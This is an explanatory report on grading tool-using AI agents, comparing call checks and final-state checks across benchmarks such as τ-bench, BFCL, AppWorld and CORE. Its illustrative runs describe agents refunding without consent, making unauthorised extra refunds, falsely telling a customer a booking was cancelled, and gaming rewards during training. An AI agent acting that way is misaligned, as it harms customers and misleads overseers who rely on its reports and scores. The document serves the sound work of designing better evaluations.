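# Grading tool-using AI agents by their tool calls and by the final database state

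## What a grader of tool-using agents has to decide

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools. Companies use agents for customer service and office work, such as looking up bookings, cancelling orders, refunding payments and sending messages. Developers usually test an agent in a simulated service before real customers use it. A serious test takes hundreds or thousands of runs, more than people can comfortably read, so a program called the grader decides whether each run passed.

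To pass or fail an agent, a grader has to decide both whether the agent left the service's records in the state they should be in and whether it got there in a way the service allows. An agent can do either without the other, and much of the difficulty of grading comes from this.

### The parts of a test

In an invented example, a customer named Dana Reyes has received order 1182 from an online shop, containing a pair of headphones at $59.90 and a charging cable at $12.00. The headphones crackle, and she wants them refunded to the credit card she paid with. She writes to the shop's support chat, where an agent answers.

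The agent can access the shop's database only through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function, such as get_order with an order number. Read calls, such as get_order, find_customer_by_email and find_customer_by_name, only retrieve information. Write calls change the stored data. The write call that matters for Dana is issue_refund, which takes an order number, an item and a payment method.

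The shop also gives the agent a written policy. The agent must first identify the customer, either by email address or by name and postcode. Refunds may go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already holds. Before changing any record, the agent must set out the details and get an explicit yes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) are among the widely used tests of tool-using agents, and *τ-bench* has very similar rules for a simulated retailer. The tools' code enforces some of those rules, for example by returning an error when a call uses an unknown payment method, but others depend on the agent alone. In Dana's shop, too, the code of issue_refund doesn't stop the agent from calling it before she has said yes.

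Dana is a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer. The model works from private instructions that contain Dana's name, email address, postcode, complaint and preferred card, and it cannot see the agent's tool calls. The agent has to ask Dana for this information because it cannot see the instructions.

Every run starts from the same records. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an account of the company's own test system, explains that testers can attribute the final state to the agent only if they know the starting point and block every other way of changing the records. Its opening example shows why a grader should not rely on the agent's own report. An AI travel agent tells a hotel guest that it has added a quiet-room request to the booking, but the field for special requests is still empty.

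The trajectory is the ordered record of a run, including its tool calls, their results and the messages exchanged. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, defines the outcome separately, as the state of the environment when the run ends. If an agent says "Your flight has been booked", that message is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

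### What the program can compare

For each task, the benchmark's author records a reference solution, a sequence of tool calls that solves it. The solution for Dana's task calls find_customer_by_email with her email address, get_order for order 1182, and then issue_refund to refund the headphones to her credit card. Running those calls on a fresh copy of the database produces the correct final records, with a $59.90 refund to her card and no other change.

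A final-state check tests whether the database is in the required state when the run ends. The grading program can compare the whole database with the correct one, or it can test a list of assertions, such as "the refund on order 1182 is $59.90". *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a test of office workflows from the software company Zapier, uses assertions and grades only the end state, so an agent that updates a sales record five times gets the same score as one that makes the same change in a single update. It also includes negative assertions, which require that something did not happen, because an agent could otherwise pass an email task by writing to everyone in the company.

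A list of assertions catches only the unwanted changes its author thought to check for. Comparing the whole database catches any unwanted change, but it works only if the task has a single correct final state. If Dana's instructions didn't say whether she wanted the money on her card or on a gift card, two agents could both act correctly and leave different databases, and the check would fail one of them. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote the simulated customer's instructions until they were satisfied that no ambiguity remained.

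A call check tests whether the agent made the required tool calls, and its strictness can vary. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), a tool-use benchmark, measures both exact match with the reference trajectory and inclusion, meaning that the required tools appear in the correct order. A looser check would ignore the order. Most versions also need to check the arguments of a call, because refunding the cable is different from refunding the headphones.

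Under a joint check, a run passes only if it passes both the final-state check and the call check. Anthropic sketches a grader that includes both checks for a refund much like Dana's. The support ticket must be marked resolved and the refund processed, and the agent must have called tools to verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation.

Some requirements can't be checked in the database. If Dana asks how much she will get back, a communication check tests whether the agent told her. The simplest version searches the agent's messages for the amount, "59.90".

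### Four ways to handle one refund

Suppose the shop's final-state check compares the whole database, and its call check requires the three reference calls, in order and with the right arguments, but allows other calls around them. Four agents handle Dana's request.

One agent follows the rules. It asks the customer for her email address, finds her account, reads the order, tells her that $59.90 will go back to her credit card, waits for her to agree, and issues the refund.

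Another agent makes the same three calls but skips the question. It reads the order, sends the money to the card and tells Dana afterwards. This is a procedural violation, meaning that it breaks a rule about how the agent must do the work. The final database is still correct, because the agent happened to choose the payment method Dana wanted. With a customer who preferred a gift card, the same behavior would have sent the money to the wrong place. The call check doesn't catch the violation either, because Dana's consent would have appeared in the messages, not among the tool calls.

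A third agent asks for Dana's name and postcode and finds her account with find_customer_by_name. The policy allows this lookup, Dana agrees to the refund, and the final database is correct. But the reference solution uses find_customer_by_email, so the run fails the call check. Microsoft describes the same problem in its hotel task, where an agent might open the support ticket first, skip a redundant check of the customer's profile, or repeat a lookup after a temporary error. Anthropic considers it too rigid to require a fixed sequence of calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers did not anticipate.

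The last agent does everything the first one did and then calls issue_refund again for the charging cable, which Dana never mentioned. That second refund is an unauthorised write, a change to stored data that her request did not permit. The call check passes the run because all three required calls are present and in order, but the final-state check finds a $12.00 refund that should not be there.

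| Run | Process | Outcome | Final-state check | Call check | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the book | Follows the policy | Right | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No consent | Breaks the consent rule | Right | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Different lookup | Follows the policy by another route | Right | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Extra refund | Adds an unauthorised write | Wrong | Fail | Pass | Fail |

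A joint check would stop the extra refund. It would also pass the run without consent and fail the run with the different lookup.

A grader gives a false pass when it passes a run that should have failed, and a false failure when it fails a run that should have passed. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) calls these false positives and false negatives and defines them formally. Let E be the grader's verdict on a run and H the verdict of an expert who has read the complete record, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The grader is right when E = H. A false pass has E = 1 and H = 0, and a false failure has E = 0 and H = 1.

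All of this depends on H, which needs its own standard. Vaghasiya and colleagues base the expert's label on whether the agent achieved the user's objective. By that standard alone, the run without consent could count as a success, because Dana has her money. It is a false pass only if obeying the policy is part of the task. Yao and colleagues treat it that way, and the shop surely would too. If a task leaves this open, it will lead to disputes that no grader can settle. Anthropic proposes a sensible test for a task, which is whether two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict on a run.

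### Repeatable verdicts and correct verdicts

People who build these graders often call them objective. Anthropic lists "objective" and "reproducible" among the strengths of graders written in code, and Yao and colleagues contrast their database comparisons with "subjective and noisy human judgments". More precisely, these graders are repeatable, because a program given the same trajectory and the same final database always returns the same verdict. Shepard and Salimans also wanted to avoid a language-model judge, which grades runs against written criteria, because one model's score would then depend on another model's opinion.

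The guarantee covers only the grading of a finished run, not a second attempt at the task. Language models generate text with some randomness, so the agent and the simulated Dana will have a slightly different conversation next time, and the new trajectory may get a different verdict.

A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. The shop's grader will pass the run that lacked consent every time, and its call check will reject the different lookup every time. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a rule that searches for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. The rule will always pass an answer that says the capital is Madrid, not Paris. Dana's communication check has the same flaw, because it would pass "I'm afraid I cannot refund the $59.90" for containing the right figure.

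Errors of this kind are hard to notice from the scores. When some human graders make mistakes, they tend to disagree with the others, which gives researchers a measurable sign of error. A single fixed rule has no second rater to compare it with. Caban argues that the usual statistics of agreement between raters are therefore undefined for such graders, so the rule's perfect consistency with itself is not evidence that it grades correctly. Running more trials does not help much, because the rule repeats the mistake whenever the agent repeats the behaviour. An agent that habitually identifies customers by name and postcode would repeatedly fail this task, while an equally good agent that asks for an email address would pass. To find the error, someone has to compare the verdicts with something outside the rule, such as an expert's reading of the runs.

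Grading still depends on human judgement, but the task writer applies it earlier, when choosing the reference calls, the records that must match and the figure to search for. Yao and colleagues describe this as accepting slow, careful annotation in exchange for fast evaluation, and they concede that a passing score may be necessary but not sufficient for success. Their example is an agent that issues a return without the user's explicit confirmation, as in Dana's second run.

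Repeatability is still useful. If a repeatable grader gives two agents different verdicts, the tester can rule out inconsistent grading as the cause. But a repeatable grader can still be wrong, and can make the same mistake thousands of times.

### What depends on the verdicts

Model rankings are the most visible use. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of language models, combines nine evaluations into one index. The company's version of AutomationBench makes up 5% of the index and is scored entirely by programmatic checks on the final state. Scores can depend heavily on how partial success is treated. Shepard and Salimans give no credit for an incomplete task. Artificial Analysis awards the share of objectives completed, but gives zero if the agent broke a guardrail, a condition that held at the start and should still hold at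 the end. A run that meets three of four objectives and breaks no guardrail therefore scores zero under Shepard and Salimans' rule and 75% under Artificial Analysis' rule.

Companies also use such scores to decide which model to deploy. Anthropic says a team with its own tests can assess a new model and switch to it within days, while a team without them faces weeks of trying it out. Caban writes that safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance also rest on benchmark scores. A false pass may therefore let an agent that skips consent reach real customers, and a company may reject a good agent because of a false failure.

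The same checks can serve as rewards in training. In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, train tool-using agents with the reward

R = α · R_traj + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length

where R_traj measures how well the agent's calls match the reference calls, R_state measures whether the final databases are equivalent, and P_length is a penalty for needlessly long sequences of calls. The weights α and γ set how much each part counts. Xu and colleagues combine the parts because valid runs are often not unique: an agent can make independent read calls in a different order, or ask a search tool for a different number of results, and still be right. Their formula is a weighted sum, so a good match on calls can partly make up for a wrong database, which a joint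 check would never allow.

A false pass does more damage in training than in a ranking, because it rewards conduct that the policy forbids. If refunds without consent earn full reward, the agent has no incentive to ask for it. While building their benchmark, Shepard and Salimans trained models against its checks, looked for tricks that earned the reward without the work, and tightened the checks in response.

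## How current benchmarks check calls and states

The shop's two checks are simplified versions of rules that current benchmarks use. In those benchmarks, a program compares each run with a reference prepared in advance, which may be a list of calls, a finished database, a set of conditions or a map of permitted paths. The choice of reference determines which of Dana's four runs would pass.

### From matching calls to comparing databases

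The first version of BFCL checked only how the model wrote a call. According to *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), it compared the call's abstract syntax tree with a reference. The tree breaks the call into the function's name, its arguments and their values, so differences in spacing don't matter. Patil and colleagues note in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025) that this method scales easily to thousands of functions. The program only parses the call, so nobody has to build a working version of the function.

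Matching syntax works well when a single call answers the request. Dana's refund takes three calls, and the agent needs the results of earlier calls to write later ones. BFCL later added tests that execute the calls, and its third version, released in September 2024, added longer conversations. Gorilla's *bfcl eval*, the notes that accompany the software, announced this version as a "state-based evaluation system". The program runs the model's calls in a simulated service and compares the resulting records with those from a reference solution.

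In *WorkBench*, Styles, Miller and colleagues (2024) argued for ignoring the calls. Their simulated office has 26 tools and five databases for the calendar, emails, website traffic, customer records and project tasks. Each of the 690 test tasks comes with code that computes the one correct set of final databases. If the request is to cancel the next meeting with Carlos, the correct calendar is the old one without that meeting, and the agent may use any sequence of calls to produce it.

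In their main example, a user asks for a new task on the "Front end" board. The agent writes "Front End", and the tool returns an error stating that only "Front end" exists. The agent then repeats the call with the correct capitalization. A grader that matches calls could fail this run for the extra call, even though the user got what they asked for. Comparing the final databases avoids this false failure.

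The misspelled call did no damage because the tool rejected it. But a comparison of final databases also passes a run in which a mistake takes effect and the agent reverses it. If the agent had put the task on the wrong board, deleted it and started again, the run would pass as long as the final records matched, even if a colleague had already begun the work. The comparison also passes an agent that does nothing when nothing needs changing, as in 18% of WorkBench's tasks. For example, if a request is to cancel meetings on a day that has none, the score doesn't show whether the agent checked the calendar.

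Styles and colleagues report side effects separately from accuracy. A failed task has side effects only if the agent changes the databases, for example by emailing the wrong person. The best agent they tested, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks.

Comparing whole databases tests both that the requested change happened and that nothing else changed. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, calls these the postcondition and the frame condition, terms from the theory of program specification. Dana's extra refund meets the postcondition but breaks the frame condition.

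### τ-bench: one correct database and a list of strings

Yao and colleagues also compare whole databases, and they add a communication check. Their reward for a run is

r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1, so a run must pass both checks. Despite its name, r_action doesn't depend on which calls the agent made. It is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one. The other factor, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required string. The name may have misled some readers: Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, say that τ-bench requires the agent's actions to match a single predetermined sequence, whereas Yao and colleagues allow different read calls along the way.

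In one retail task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Mei will take whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The task record stores one write call, which returns the bottle and refunds her credit card, and two strings, "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look up anything and phrase its messages freely. It passes if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and both figures appear anywhere in its messages, even if it matched them to the wrong options.

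As in Dana's shop, running the stored calls produces the target database, so an error in those calls becomes an error in the target. Princeton HAL's benchmark page lists known issues, such as incorrect answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

A fault in the tools' own code, by contrast, affects both databases equally. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a re-implementation of τ-bench's successor, documents such a fault in the original banking tools. A tool meant to file a report about an interest discrepancy saves nothing, because the developers never declared the table it writes to. The target database therefore lacks the report too, and an agent matches it whether or not it files the report. Detecting a missing call would require a separate check.

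Dana's four runs would get the same verdicts from τ-bench as from the shop's final-state check, so the run without consent would still pass.

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

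where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^4 of only 15/70, or about 0.21. Such a demanding measure also magnifies false failures. If a grader failed one good run in twenty at random, an agent that never made a mistake would have a pass^8 of 0.95⁸, or about 0.66.

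### τ²-bench: five criteria, chosen task by task

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telephone company to the benchmark, along with more ways to define success. A task can use any of five criteria:

- The database check compares the final database with the target, as in τ-bench.
- The communication check searches the agent's messages for required information, also as in τ-bench.
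- Status assertions test particular conditions in the final state, for example whether the customer's phone has service.
- Natural-language assertions describe something that should be true of the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue".
- Action matching tests whether every call in the reference solution appears in the trajectory.

Action matching is a loose call check that ignores the order of calls and doesn't penalize extra ones. It would give Dana's four runs the same verdicts as the shop's call check.

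With these criteria, a task author could build a joint check by selecting both the database check and action matching. But Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) report in *A Matter of TASTE* that in most tasks the main reward leaves out action and communication checks and uses only the final state. Researchers usually report τ-bench results this way too.

The current release, τ³-bench, includes more than 75 task fixes and a new banking service. EvalScope's documentation of τ³-bench reproduces an airline task that shows how much the choice of criteria matters. A customer named Emma Kim wants to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't let her cancel. If the agent refuses, she will argue that she was told she didn't need insurance. The task record contains a natural-language assertion, "Agent should refuse to proceed with the cancellation." But the record lists only the database and communication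 checks as criteria for the reward, so the assertion doesn't affect the reward.

Only the database and communication checks count. The record contains no reference calls, so the target database is the same as the starting one. It also contains no required strings, so the communication check has no text to search for. An agent therefore passes if it leaves the data unchanged, even if it falsely tells Emma that it cancelled her booking.

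In telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools. The customer can toggle airplane mode or restart the phone when the agent suggests it, while the agent works on the company's records. Barres and colleagues used a program to build these tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with functions that create it, functions that fix it, and assertions that are true once it is fixed. For example, one function might turn on airplane mode, another might turn it off, and an assertion might check that the phone is connected. The program generated 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues selected 114. It also confirmed that the reference fixes satisfied every assertion and that the problem persisted until all the fixes were in place.

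According to the paper, assertions alone decide whether a telecom run passes. That makes sense for troubleshooting, where a customer may try several settings before the phone works and the final settings can reasonably differ. But relying on assertions alone leaves most of the frame condition, the requirement that nothing else changes, untested. If the agent restored the customer's connection but also enabled roaming on a line she never mentioned, an assertion about the connection would still hold.

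Faults that neither the agent nor the customer can fix appear to be an exception. According to *Tau3 Bench*, an unsigned online guide to the task code, the expected solution in such tasks is a transfer to a human, and the tasks combine assertions with action matching. A state check can determine little about the agent's work from a phone that is still broken at the end, so the grader has to check for the transfer call.

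Inspect Evals scores most of the new banking tasks by replaying the required actions and comparing the resulting database with the agent's final database. It scores the rest by checking whether the agent performed the required actions.

Inspect Evals describes its τ²-bench telecom rule as requiring both correct tool calls and a matching final state, whereas Barres and colleagues describe assertions alone. The difference may lie only in the descriptions. GPT-5 scored 0.939 on telecom in the Inspect version and 0.958 on the official leaderboard, a gap within the margin of error. Still, anyone comparing two τ²-bench scores should check which criteria each program used.

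### BFCL: comparing states and results after every turn

BFCL's current rule for long conversations is harder to classify. In version 2026.3.23, whose source code Kovalenko and Redchych read, each conversation has several user messages, all written in advance, and a reference solution for each message. The program runs the model's calls on one copy of the simulated services and the reference calls on another.

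After each of these turns, the program checks that every public attribute is equal in the two copies. An attribute is a piece of data that a service holds, such as its files or messages, and it is public if its name doesn't begin with an underscore. The program also checks that each result the reference calls returned in that turn appears among the results the model's calls have returned so far in the conversation.

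This requirement on results makes the rule a partial joint check of calls and state. A model that leaves the right state but never makes a necessary lookup will fail, because the lookup's result is missing. The code that Kovalenko and Redchych examined therefore checks more than the final state, although BFCL's developers call the system state-based and even the abstract of *CAREFUL-BENCH* describes the checker as using only the final state, not the calls.

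The program compares what the calls returned, not which functions returned it, so this isn't a full call check. In Dana's shop, a lookup by name would satisfy the requirement if it returned the same customer record as a lookup by email. The developers wrote a check on the order of calls but disabled it, so order doesn't matter either.

Extra calls don't lower a model's score as long as the public state still matches. A model can delete a file and recreate it, or read the same inbox four times, and score the same as a model that made only the reference calls. The check also ignores private attributes, including the simulated file system's current directory, so moving to the wrong directory goes undetected unless a later call exposes the mistake.

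Agents that ask permission are especially likely to fail under this rule. The user's messages are fixed, so the agent's questions go unanswered, and a turn without any call fails whenever the reference makes one. In the basic category, 322 of the 734 reference turns include a call that Kovalenko and Redchych class as destructive, such as deleting a file, sending a message or booking a flight, and no confirmation precedes any of them. An agent trained to follow the consent rule in Dana's shop would fail these turns because it would wait for confirmation.

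### Milestones, minefields and unit tests

*ToolSandbox*, from Apple, checks events during the run as well as its outcome. Lu and colleagues call the events that must happen milestones. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The task has four milestones:

1. The settings database shows cellular service switched on.
2. The agent calls search_contacts with the right arguments, before or after the first milestone.
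3. The agent calls send_message with the right arguments, after both of these.
4. The messaging database then contains a message with exactly the right number and roughly the right text.

One approach combines call checks and state checks, and requires a set order only where one step depends on another. For example, an agent asked to send a message can try to send it, get an error because the service is off, switch the service on and try again.

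For each milestone, the grader scores how closely each turn of the conversation matches it, from 0 to 1. It then assigns milestones to turns in whatever permitted order gives the highest average. A database row's score is the geometric mean of its column scores. If the phone number is exact and the text has a similarity of 0.64, the row scores √(1 × 0.64) = 0.8. If the number is wrong, the row scores 0 even if the text is perfect. Across milestones, the grader takes an ordinary average, so missing one doesn't reduce the whole score to 0. An agent that switched on the service and found the contact but never sent anything would score (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

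Minefields are events that must not happen, and the final score is

score = milestone score × (1 if no minefield matches, otherwise 0)

Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for tasks that the agent can't complete with its tools. In one, the agent is asked how many days remain until a date but has no tool that provides the current time. Any call to timestamp_diff would have to use an invented time, so that call is a minefield and reduces the whole score to zero.

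The grader is weaker at catching unauthorised writes. If the agent sends the right message and then a second one to a stranger, the grader can match the last milestone to the turn before the second message, so the average doesn't fall. To catch the second message, the test's author has to define a minefield or add a guardrail, which checks whether a given database changed between two milestones.

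Trivedi and colleagues designed AppWorld (2024) with such changes in mind. It has 750 tasks and simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail and Venmo, with 101 database tables, according to *ProST* (2025), a study on training small models to work together. Unit tests, small programs that each test one condition, examine what changed in the database during a run.

Abrich describes the tests for a task in which the agent must request money on Venmo from each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. Besides the agent's answer, the tests check which tables changed, whether existing payment requests are intact, and whether each new request matches an expected share. Checking which tables changed covers much of the frame condition without a full comparison of the database, since an agent that also changed an unrelated table should fail.

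The tests can miss errors in tables that are supposed to change. The reference solution sends three payment requests for a shared dinner. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two requests, and every test still passed. The tests match new requests to expected shares by receiver, which merges the duplicate with the original, and no test counts the requests. A comparison of whole databases would have failed the run.

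Abrich repeated the last write in tasks built from 16 templates. In five of the templates, the repetition added a write. The tests rejected the extra write in three of these and accepted it in two. Adding one test per template to count the new records caught the duplicates that the original tests had accepted, without failing any correct run. AppWorld's own guide for task authors recommends this kind of count. Abrich edited the runs by hand after reading the tests, so these figures show that the tests can accept duplicate writes, but don't measure how often agents send them.

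### Scoring the whole path

Other benchmarks score the trajectory, usually with partial credit. *TRAJECT-Bench* has no target database, and most of its tools look up things such as flights, hotels or songs. Its exact-match score counts a run as correct only if the names of the tools the model called exactly match those in the reference. Its inclusion score is the share of the reference tools that the model called, so unnecessary calls don't lower it. The paper's introduction connects these scores with the order of calls, but its definition of inclusion doesn't mention order. A separate score covers the arguments.

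For indirectly worded requests that needed several independent tools, for example, Claude 3.7 scored 0.135 on exact match but 0.554 on inclusion. It typically called more than half of the required tools but seldom exactly the right set. Models sometimes miss a tool and sometimes call one too many, and the exact-match score alone doesn't distinguish these errors. To make exact matching workable, the benchmark's developers removed tools that did the same job, which a company with overlapping tools can't do. The problem of Dana's two lookups should therefore rarely arise in the benchmark.

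*CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) replaces the single reference with a map of valid paths, because an agent can reach the right state by dangerous means. For example, an agent might transfer money to the wrong account and then reverse the transfer. The final balance is correct, but if the network had failed between the two calls, the money would have stayed in the wrong account.

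The map is a deterministic finite automaton, a set of states connected by arrows, where each arrow stands for a tool call with particular arguments. The grader follows the agent's calls from state to state. It drops any call that leaves the state unchanged, which includes all read calls. If the current state has no arrow for a call, the grader records the call as harmful and stays in the same state, so that a later valid call can still advance the run. An automaton can therefore express rules about when a call is allowed, for example by including an arrow for transferring funds only after authorisation.

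One of the examples is a farm rover that has to water a plant. The valid path has six calls, which unlock the safety catch, move the rover, scan, open the valve, water the plant and log the result. Suppose the rover first tries to open the wrong valve, which the safety catch prevents, and then follows the path exactly. A final-state check would pass the run. CORE gives it five scores:

- Path correctness depends on the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. With distance d between sequences of lengths a and b, the score is 1 − 2d / (a + b + d). Here that is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86.
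- A composite score averages path correctness with a measure of whether the matching calls came in the right order. They did, so the result is about 0.93.
- The harmful-call rate is 1/7, or about 0.14.
- Efficiency compares the length of a valid path with the number of calls the agent made, including read calls. It is 6/7, or about 0.86.
- Prefix criticality gives more weight to early mistakes, since they can affect everything that follows.

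For a run of N calls, after the grader has dropped those that changed nothing, prefix criticality is

1 − (1 − β) / (1 − β^N) × Σ m_k β^k

where k counts the calls from 0 and m_k is 1 for a harmful call and 0 otherwise. The parameter β lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values put more weight on the start. With β = 0.5, the rover's mistake on its first call gives a score of about 0.50. The same mistake on its last call would give 0.99.

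These scores separate runs that a final-state check treats as equal, but they depend on how complete the map is. CORE counts every call without an arrow as harmful, whether the call was dangerous or the map's author didn't think of it. In Dana's shop, the lookup by name would count as harmless only if the author had listed it. The map covers only tool calls, so it would still leave out her consent. Testers also have to decide for themselves which combination of scores counts as a pass.

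The table sets out which parts of a run can change the result under each rule.

| Rule | What affects the result | What has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | All five final databases | The calls and their order; mistakes that the agent fully reversed |
| τ-bench | The whole final database; required strings in the agent's messages | Read calls; whether the customer consented |
| τ²-bench, most tasks outside telecom | The whole final database; required strings, if the task counts them | Reference calls and natural-language assertions that the task doesn't count |
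| τ²-bench, telecom | Listed conditions in the final state | Changes that no condition covers; the calls, except apparently in tasks with no possible fix |
| τ²-bench, action matching | Whether each reference call appears | Order; extra calls; the final state |
| BFCL, multi-turn | Public attributes after each turn; results of the reference calls | Order; private attributes; extra calls that leave the public state correct |
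| ToolSandbox | Milestones, in any permitted order; minefields | Number of calls; changes that no milestone, minefield or guardrail covers |
| AppWorld | Which tables changed; values in new records; the agent's answer | The route taken; duplicate records, where no test counts them |
| TRAJECT-Bench, exact match | Whether the names of the tools called are exactly those in the reference | Arguments |
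| TRAJECT-Bench, inclusion | Share of the reference tools that the model called | Arguments; extra calls |
| CORE | Calls that change the state or have no arrow, with their arguments and order; for efficiency, all calls | Messages to the user; read calls, except for efficiency |

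## What requiring both checks can and cannot establish

A developer who doesn't trust either check alone can require both. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that watch a short first-person video and carry out a request about it, such as adding a particular wine to a shopping cart. A run passes if the agent makes every call in the reference solution, in any order and with or without extra calls, and if its final database matches the one that the reference calls produce. The benchmark's main score is the share of runs that pass. Much of how such a rule behaves follows from logic, so it holds for any agent and any set of tasks.

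### Why many runs end in the same state

Let s₀ be the starting database and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ the write calls that the tools accepted, in order. In τ-bench, as Yao and colleagues specify, the tools are deterministic, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect. The final database is therefore

s_final = wₙ(… w₂(w₁(s₀)) …)

Read calls, messages and rejected write calls don't appear in this formula, so two runs can differ in all of them and still end in the same state. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions against a policy, describes an airline task in which the agent attempted a write call after wrongly stating that a flight existed on the requested date. The tool could not find the flight, so the database didn't change, and the run earned full reward.

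Accepted write calls can also differ between runs that end in the same state. Two changes to unrelated records usually give the same result in either order, an agent can split one change into two, and a change followed by its exact reversal leaves the final state unchanged. Some test environments rule out that last case. The one in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) has no operation that restores an earlier state, so an agent can't undo a mistake before the final comparison.

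Each trajectory leads to exactly one final state, but several trajectories can lead to the same state, so a program that sees only the final state can't work out which trajectory led there.

The final-state check needs a definition of "the same state". If the shop's software numbers new records as it creates them, two correct runs may store the same goods under different numbers. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ignores newly assigned cart-item numbers and the order of items in the cart, but still compares products, quantities and prices. A strict comparison of the raw data would have failed one correct shopping run.

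### What each match leaves open

Dana's reference solution finds the customer, reads the order and refunds the headphones. The three runs below show what a grader can't infer from a match. The call check here accepts calls in any order and allows extra calls, as in *EgoBench* and τ²-bench's action matching.

| Calls the agent made | State matches | Contains the reference calls | What went wrong |
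|---|---|---|---|
| read order → refund headphones | Yes | No | The agent never identified the customer |
| find customer → read order → refund headphones → refund headphones again | No | Yes | Dana received the money twice |
| refund headphones → find customer → read order | Yes | Yes | The agent identified the customer only after paying |

A matching state doesn't imply matching calls, the reference calls don't imply a matching state, and passing both checks doesn't imply acceptable conduct.

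*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a test of customer-service and sales workflows from Salesforce, describes a run that resembles the double refund. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a $15.50 checkout that should earn the customer 155 loyalty points. The agent took the payment, sent the receipt, awarded the points and logged the transaction. The simulated user then kept asking for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had never returned. The agent wrongly said it had made up its earlier result, and later ran the whole checkout again. The checks on calls, arguments, order and the agent's reply all passed, but the state check failed the run because the customer had 310 points.

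This state check tested only the loyalty balance. If the agent had repeated the payment but not awarded the points again, the balance would have stayed at 155 and the run would apparently have passed. Of the benchmark's 555 tasks, 355 have no state check.

The call check matters most when the final database state shows little about what the agent did. In a τ²-bench task that EvalScope's *tau2 bench* reproduces, a customer, Raj Sanchez, wants to cancel a flight and, if the agent refuses, will say that another representative approved it. The reference solution makes only two read calls, to look up his profile and his reservation, so an agent that does nothing matches the target database, as in Emma Kim's task. A call check would require the agent to look up the reservation.

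Agents often skip required lookups even in runs that change the right records. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in a standard agent's successful runs, 25.4% of accepted write calls in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks came without an earlier lookup that the policy required. A call check would catch such an omission only if the reference solution included the lookup.

Requiring both checks would also fail agents that found the same information in another way. *Forethought* (2026) lists correct outputs that a standard grading pipeline had rejected. In one, the agent opened a folder and then searched it, while the reference searched the folder without opening it first. In another, the agent retrieved a support ticket by listing all of the user's tickets.

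*EgoBench* reports results for each check and for both together, which shows how often the two disagree. In ordinary conversations with the simulated user, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the call check in 47.08% of tasks, the state check in 40.86% and both in 36.21%. So in 10.87% of tasks it made every reference call but left the database in the wrong state, and in 4.65% it reached the right state without making every reference call. When the user gave all the instructions in one message, the pattern reversed, and the model passed only the call check in 2.22% of tasks and only the state check in 11.05%.

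Two checks can produce the same score and still disagree on individual tasks. Qwen3-VL-235B had a 5.66% pass rate on each check in the conversational tasks but passed both in only 3.27% of them, so the checks gave opposite verdicts in almost 5% of tasks. These figures don't show which verdicts were wrong. The 11.05% may include cases where the agent guessed correctly or used a different but valid lookup.

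With deterministic tools, a run can't pass the call check and fail the state check if the call check requires the exact reference sequence and allows no other calls. Such a run makes the same write calls from the same starting point, so its final database must match the reference. Adding the state check can therefore change a verdict only when the call check allows extra or reordered calls.

### The trade-off between false passes and false failures

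Let S be the verdict of the final-state check and C the verdict of the call check, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The joint verdict is J = S × C. H is again the expert's verdict.

A false pass by the joint check needs S = 1, C = 1 and H = 0. Every such run is also a false pass for each check alone. If FP is the number of false passes, then

FP_J ≤ min(FP_S, FP_C)

A false failure needs H = 1 and at least one check that fails the run. Every good run that either check rejects is therefore a false failure of the joint check. If FF is the number of false failures, and FF_both counts the good runs that both checks reject, then

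FF_J = FF_S + FF_C − FF_both

and so

max(FF_S, FF_C) ≤ FF_J ≤ FF_S + FF_C

A joint check can't produce more false passes or fewer false failures than either check alone. If there are B bad runs, the joint check has at least FP_S + FP_C − B false passes (FP_J), because the bad runs that pass one check must overlap with those that pass the other when the two counts add up to more than B.

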